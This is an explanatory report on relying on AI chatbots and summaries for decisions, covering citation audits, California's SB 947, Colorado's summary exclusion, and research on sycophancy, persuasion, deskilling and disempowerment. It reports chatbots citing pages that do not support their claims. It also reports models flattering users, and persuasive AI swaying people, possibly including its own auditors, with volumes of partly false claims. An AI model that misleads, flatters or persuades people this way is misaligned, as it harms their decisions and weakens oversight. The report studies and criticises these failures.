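In a separate trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about claims it was already investigating. The charity chose claims that were circulating as misinformation, so the count cannot be read as an error rate, but it does show that chatbots are a poor way to settle disputed claims. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly found no such report, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

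Answers can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. An agency that checked only whether each sentence was true would find nothing wrong with the summary that left out the cleaner's payment dates.

### Whether citations support the answer, and whether anyone opens them

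Suppliers often respond to these worries by adding citations. An assistant that uses *retrieval* searches a set of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. It links to the sources, so the reader can in principle check every claim.

Sourcing was the biggest problem in the broadcasters' study. The EBU found citations to pages that didn't contain the claim, and links to pages that didn't exist. Yle called some references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research without supporting the text. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The list included a page on first-class train seats and another on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers.

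Of 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. Some assistants changed the words, some attributed them to the wrong person and some apparently made them up. An official therefore still has to check any quotation in a summary against the original.

An AI can also cite a source for a false conclusion when the source doesn't address the question. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. An AI that reasoned the same way about a benefits file would conclude that a claimant is paid monthly because the file contains no letter about four-weekly pay.

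Few people seem to check the sources behind a chatbot's answers. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences found that 4 per cent of respondents in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. But these percentages include people who don't use chatbots at all, and only about 10 per cent of people worldwide use them for news each week. The gap may therefore mostly reflect how many people use each.

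*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a more useful figure: one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is still self-reported, and most of these users were probably not making decisions about someone's income. A caseworker making such a decision has more reason to check the sources, but also less time to do it.

The agency can test its own summaries instead of relying on surveys. An auditor could take 200 of them and check whether each cited page exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Even a small failure rate per sentence can affect many summaries. If 95 per cent of sentences are properly supported, only about 60 per cent of ten-sentence summaries will be fully supported, assuming failures are independent.

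Checking citations can't reveal omissions, so a second auditor should read the original file without seeing the summary and list the facts that would change the decision. Comparing that list with the summary shows what the summary left out. The agency could also log how often caseworkers open cited documents before they decide, since a document that nobody opened has not served as a check.

### When the alternative is worse

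The realistic alternative to asking an AI for facts may be a hurried web search, rather than the careful reading of the evidence that critics often compare it with. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

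In an experiment with false stories from foreign governments, chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time on average, and they were less likely than search engines to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results, so "AI" is too broad a category for an agency to approve or ban. The experiment didn't cover other kinds of error, and it doesn't show whether chatbots omit less than search engines do.

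The case for using AI is strongest for general facts that an official would otherwise look up on the web. For example, a caseworker could ask a chatbot which employers commonly pay every four weeks, then open the sources it cites. The case is weaker for facts about a particular claimant, because the agency already has the claimant's file.

Even bad summaries may help overworked caseworkers catch more errors than they could without them. In their 700 hours a month, the agency's caseworkers can read only 1,400 of the 10,000 original files. If the model makes 200 errors a month and the caseworkers choose files at random, they will see about 28 errors and catch 17 of them. If reading a summary takes two minutes, they can read all 10,000 summaries in 333 hours and, at a catch rate of 12 per cent, find 24 errors. That is seven more errors in less than half the time.

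This result holds only if caseworkers can read a summary in less than six minutes, a fifth of the time it takes to read the original file, because reading the file catches five times as many errors per claim. It also depends on the agency having no idea which claims contain errors. If the agency can pick out 1,400 doubtful claims that contain even half of the errors, caseworkers would catch 60 by reading those files. The calculation leaves out correct outputs that caseworkers overturn, and including them could make reading all 10,000 summaries look much worse.

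A better use of AI is to help the caseworker find the original evidence. A retrieval tool could show her the payslips, with the two payment dates highlighted, instead of describing them. It could also find an important document on page 140 of a file, which she might never reach alone. The tool could still miss a document, so she would need to be able to search the whole file, but she would not have to rely on its description of the payslips.

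### Corroboration under California's SB 947

*Corroboration* means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the same system. A California law requires a version of it for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. National Law Review reports that the governor signed the law, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 30 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to public and private employers, but only in their dealings with employees, so it would not help a benefits claimant.

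Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system when making such a decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on an output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. It may not use an output for the decision if it can't corroborate that output or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Uncertainty therefore counts in the employee's favour, which is a better default than letting an output stand unless someone disproves it.

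The difficulty is that the Act lets the reviewer use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system) or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. An employer can therefore satisfy the wording by checking the output only against the data that produced it.

Suppose a cleaning company's software flags an employee for arriving late 12 times, and a manager has to corroborate this before dismissing her. Whether she finds a mistake depends on where it arose:

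| What the manager checks | Could it reveal that the software miscounted? | Could it reveal that the clock was ten minutes fast? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's summary | Probably not | No |
| The clock-in records | Yes | No |
| A supervisor who saw her arrive | Yes | Yes |

The clock-in records are a much better check on the software than its summary. But if the clock was wrong, the manager will find 12 late arrivals in the records and confirm a false accusation. The Act then requires the employer to tell the employee that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, which may discourage her from contesting it.

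Earlier versions were stricter. An analysis by the California Legislature describes one that applied the duty whenever an employer used an output to help it decide. A later version applied the duty only to employers that relied "primarily" on an output, but the California Legislature analysis shows that it still required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation". The enacted text drops that phrase. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lawmakers also removed "deactivation", the word for what Uber did to its drivers, from the decisions that trigger the duty. The digests also show that lawmakers replaced an employee's right to a copy of 12 months of her data with a right to a description of it.

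Some legal commentary overstates what the Act requires. National Law Review writes that employers can't use a system whose output a reviewer cannot "independently verify or corroborate", but the Act's provision on corroboration doesn't include the word "independently". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) writes that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and interviews, but the Act lists these only as examples of what supporting information "may include". Both descriptions are still good advice for an employer that wants to avoid dismissing the wrong person.

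The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could argue that it had no duty to corroborate the software's flag because the flag was only one consideration, alongside a manager's general impression of the employee. The Act partly prevents this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in legal proceedings that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

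The penalty is $500 per violation, which may be negligible for a large employer. California's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief while it investigates, and public prosecutors can sue. An earlier draft let workers bring their own claims for damages, but that provision was dropped.

### Colorado's exclusion for summaries

Colorado's law may not cover an AI summary at all. The text passed by the Colorado General Assembly excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The exclusion is understandable, since a lender might otherwise have to notify applicants because an employee had used software to translate a letter.

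But a summary can determine a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a private insurer in Colorado uses a language model to summarise medical records, and an employee decides from the summary whether to pay for a patient's care in a nursing home. The summary leaves out a fall the patient had last week, and the employee refuses to pay. If the tool falls within the exclusion, the patient has no right under this law to a notice, an explanation or human review. The requirement that a reviewer consider "primary evidence" never applies, although reading the original records would have exposed the omission. If the tool had instead produced a risk score that influenced the employee slightly, the patient could have had all these protections.

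The law contains a second, narrower exclusion for summaries, which applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. The patient could argue that the model made an inference when it treated the fall as unimportant. The insurer would probably rely on the first exclusion instead, because that one has no such condition and removes the tool from the law's basic definition. Her best reply may be that the first exclusion refers to human review "of administrative processing", and that deciding whether she needs care is not administrative. The phrase is unclear enough that a court could accept either reading.

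A separate exclusion covers general-purpose chatbots that answer consumers' questions, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. An insurer's employee might break that policy by pasting the patient's records into a public chatbot and asking for a summary. The insurer could cite the policy to claim the exclusion, but the patient could reply that the employee plainly intended to use the chatbot for the decision.

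Lawmakers could close most of this gap without regulating every translation tool. They could exempt summaries only when the decision-maker has also consulted the original records, and require the company to keep evidence of this. An insurer would then have to tell patients when its employees had read only the summary, but would have no other new duties towards patients.

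## What AI advice does to the user's own judgement

People also ask AI systems for advice on their own decisions. After the fictional agency suspends her payment, for example, the cleaner might ask a chatbot whether to appeal. According to a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

A conversation like this can lead to a worse decision even if everything in the answer is true. The cleaner may leave out a fact that the answer depends on. The chatbot may simply agree with her, or talk her into something. She may get out of practice at working things out, or let the chatbot choose for her.

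### Why good answers don't reach the user

In an Oxford-led trial, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to act out medical scenarios and work out what was wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios when tested alone. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was no better than people managed without a model, and attributes the gap between the models' results and their users' to users' difficulty in providing the necessary context.

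The cleaner would face the same difficulty. She might write, "They stopped my benefit because I earned too much. Should I appeal?" She might not mention that she is paid every four weeks, because she doesn't know it matters, but a good adviser would ask how often she is paid.

Chatbots often give advice without asking questions first. Hua and colleagues tested three models in July 2026 with four scripted patients, one of whom writes that he is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that he has diabetes and skipped his insulin, so this could be an emergency. All three models first replied with home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness or medication. Across all four cases, nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

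When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask first, none of the 12 showed this habit. But only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication, so a model that asks first may still not ask the right questions. The study ran each script once per model and involved no real patients, so it shows that current models have the habit but not how often it harms anyone.

AI advice has other problems besides missing context. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 laypeople in Germany to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

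| Share of cases judged correctly | Before ChatGPT's advice | After | Before Ada's advice | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases for a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall, but it made people worse at recognising when they didn't need a doctor. Of the 50 participants who changed their minds after reading it, 39 chose more urgent care. In separate interviews, some people said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information or confused by advice that contradicted their first impression, and decided to see a doctor to resolve the doubt. One complained that ChatGPT had listed the worst diagnoses first.

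An unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed emergency, so the unchanged accuracy may hide some benefit. Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, although those gains were not statistically significant. The trial used ChatGPT as it was in March 2024, so its specific results may date sooner than its broader finding that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well people do with it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reached the same conclusion from 7,336 conversations in which people used a model to answer test questions.

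### Advice that agrees with the user

How someone describes a problem can also influence the AI's answer. Hua and colleagues describe a test of ChatGPT Health in which the tool's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them excessively. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen. On average, 11 AI models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

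To test how sycophancy affects people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic version and half a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers as better and were more likely to want to use it again. In *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported similar effects from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

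These experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one, which may itself have persuaded people that they were at fault. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show how much flattery changed people's views compared with using no AI. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

An ordinary chatbot may moderate people's views. In the regression results of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with a standard model appeared to slightly weaken participants' initial leanings compared with a control group, while a more sycophantic version had no clear effect. This evidence is limited, but it is a reason not to assume that every chatbot conversation makes people more certain they are right.

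People may prefer a sycophantic AI even when it is worse for them. In five studies with 3,075 participants, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people given a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. By the end of one three-week study, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family.

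The porter with the undeclared second job might complain to a chatbot that the benefits agency has punished him for working hard. Sympathy would do him no harm, but if the chatbot also tells him he did nothing wrong, he may put off declaring the job while the overpayment grows.

### Advice that changes the user's mind

Unlike a flattering chatbot, which confirms what the user already thinks, a persuasive one moves her towards what somebody else wants. For example, an agency could instruct a chatbot to discourage appeals, or a company that takes a share of any arrears could instruct one to encourage them.

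*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments on AI persuasion with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and were paid to research them. A later experiment brought back 43 of the debaters after they had practised against the AI that beat them. It also tested an AI restricted to human speed and message length.

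| Persuader | Average words per message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 6.0 points smaller |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | – |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that advantage mainly to the number of factual claims, which was about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. But the coached debaters seem to have made only four or five and were just as persuasive as the restricted AI, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

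The quantity of claims mattered more than their accuracy. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had made more false claims. This worries Hackenburg and colleagues partly because an AI system could persuade the people who audit it in the same way. A caseworker who asks an AI agent to justify a suspension might find it harder to disagree with 300 fluent words than with 50.

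Talking to the AI also changed what people did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average than a control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7p more. These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants had another chance to give about four and a half months later.

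These results show what an AI can do when someone instructs it to persuade paid participants, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary advice. But even a brief change of mind can alter many decisions. If a chatbot persuades the cleaner not to appeal, she could miss the one-month deadline before the effect wears off.

### Loss of skill

AI advice may also leave people less able to manage without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. According to The Decoder, it examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures. Afterwards, the rate for procedures without AI was 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5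 percentage points for the drop.

The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, and their detection rate might have fallen too, for instance because of heavier workloads. Doctors may also have started using AI mainly for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the remaining patients. The drop persisted in an analysis that included age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

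Even if AI was the cause, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention when the software wasn't marking suspicious areas for them. Doctors who have lost skill need training, whereas a reminder may be enough for those who are inattentive.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets colonoscopy data from Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI. Both results could be right, since a doctor who looks first and then compares her findings with the software's may learn from it, while one who waits for the software to mark something may get worse.

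A loss of skill also has to be weighed against the tool's benefits. Scimex notes that many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 34.4 per cent of procedures with AI (an invented figure), and that using it does cause their unaided rate to fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. They would then find more adenomas overall if they had AI for more than half of their procedures. But this calculation leaves out the doctor's role in checking the software. A doctor who relies on it may be out of practice when it fails, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

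### Letting AI make the choice

People sometimes ask AI to make a decision for them rather than help them decide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

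A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Each part of the definition has its own measure:

- *Reality distortion potential* is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him. This was the most common severe type, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
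- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when a user relies on the AI for moral verdicts, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when she leaves value-laden decisions or actions to it. In some conversations, users had the AI write dozens of romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

The severe forms of the last two occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

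The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taking actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted messages the AI had written for them, saying, for example, "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

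Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four researchers list the company as their affiliation. The researchers also used Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen out irrelevant conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the rest. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counts as close enough when a person chose "severe". The researchers published their prompts, so other developers can apply the same method, but outsiders can't check the private conversations.

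The company did publish some unflattering results. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the increase, because the mix of users who gave ratings may also have changed.

### When delegating is a choice of one's own

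People can let an AI system do something for them without losing control. If the cleaner has decided to appeal and asks a chatbot to write the letter, she gets what she wants with less effort, and her appeal may be better. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not necessarily disempowering, and neither is losing a skill. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars but still chooses where to go.

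It is different if she asks the chatbot whether an appeal is worth the stress and accepts its answer without thinking. How much stress £1,000 is worth depends on her circumstances and what matters to her, which the chatbot can only guess. She could still reasonably delegate this choice, as people do when they ask a trusted friend to decide for them. For the choice to remain meaningfully hers, she should know what she is handing over, have some reason to trust the adviser, and be able to change her mind before the deadline.

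The measures in *Who's in Charge?* can't always distinguish these cases. The paper rates a conversation as moderate if the user regularly delegates significant decisions or keeps asking "what should I do", which someone new to the benefits system might sensibly do. It also assumes that people have authentic values which advice can distort, although people often discover what they value by talking to others. If the chatbot convinces the cleaner that she deserves the money and shouldn't be ashamed to claim it, it has changed her values, perhaps for the better. It would be better to test whether she still agrees a few months later than whether she changed her mind.

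Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before encouraging them to decide for themselves. A chatbot should tell someone with symptoms of a heart attack to call an ambulance.

### Designs that keep the user thinking

AI advice seems to help most when the tool knows more than the user, gets the relevant facts and gives an answer the user can act on. Ada's results fit this description, although the researchers, not the participants, entered the symptoms. In the interviews, people also liked that Ada gave figures, such as how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms had a particular condition. But not every tool built for health advice is accurate. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review, found that the accuracy of symptom apps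 ranged from 11.5 to 90 per cent.

A chatbot can get the relevant facts by asking for them. At Google, Sayres and colleagues built a health chatbot that asks questions in one column and shows its best answer so far in another. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both this chatbot and a standard one, without telling them which was which. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. The study didn't measure whether they made better decisions, and Cheng's participants also gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

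The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested also told the models to summarise the conversation for a clinician. Ten of the 12 conversations then included a summary, compared with none before. The cleaner could show a welfare adviser a note such as "paid every four weeks, paydays on 1 and 29 March", and the adviser could check the advice before the cleaner acted on it.

A chatbot can also prompt its user to consider what she has left out. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. The porter's chatbot could ask how the agency sees his second job before commenting on whether he was treated fairly. Shorter answers might also help by giving people more opportunity to question each claim. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tested only whether the restricted AI was less persuasive, not whether people made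 better decisions.

Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend that professionals practise regularly without AI. People who use a chatbot for private decisions could write down their own view before they ask, as some reviewers do, but few are likely to do this unless the chatbot prompts them.

Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings have little incentive to add such prompts, since users tend to rate agreement highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to choose among Claude's answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Instead of using these ratings, developers could ask users a few weeks later whether they would make the same decision again.
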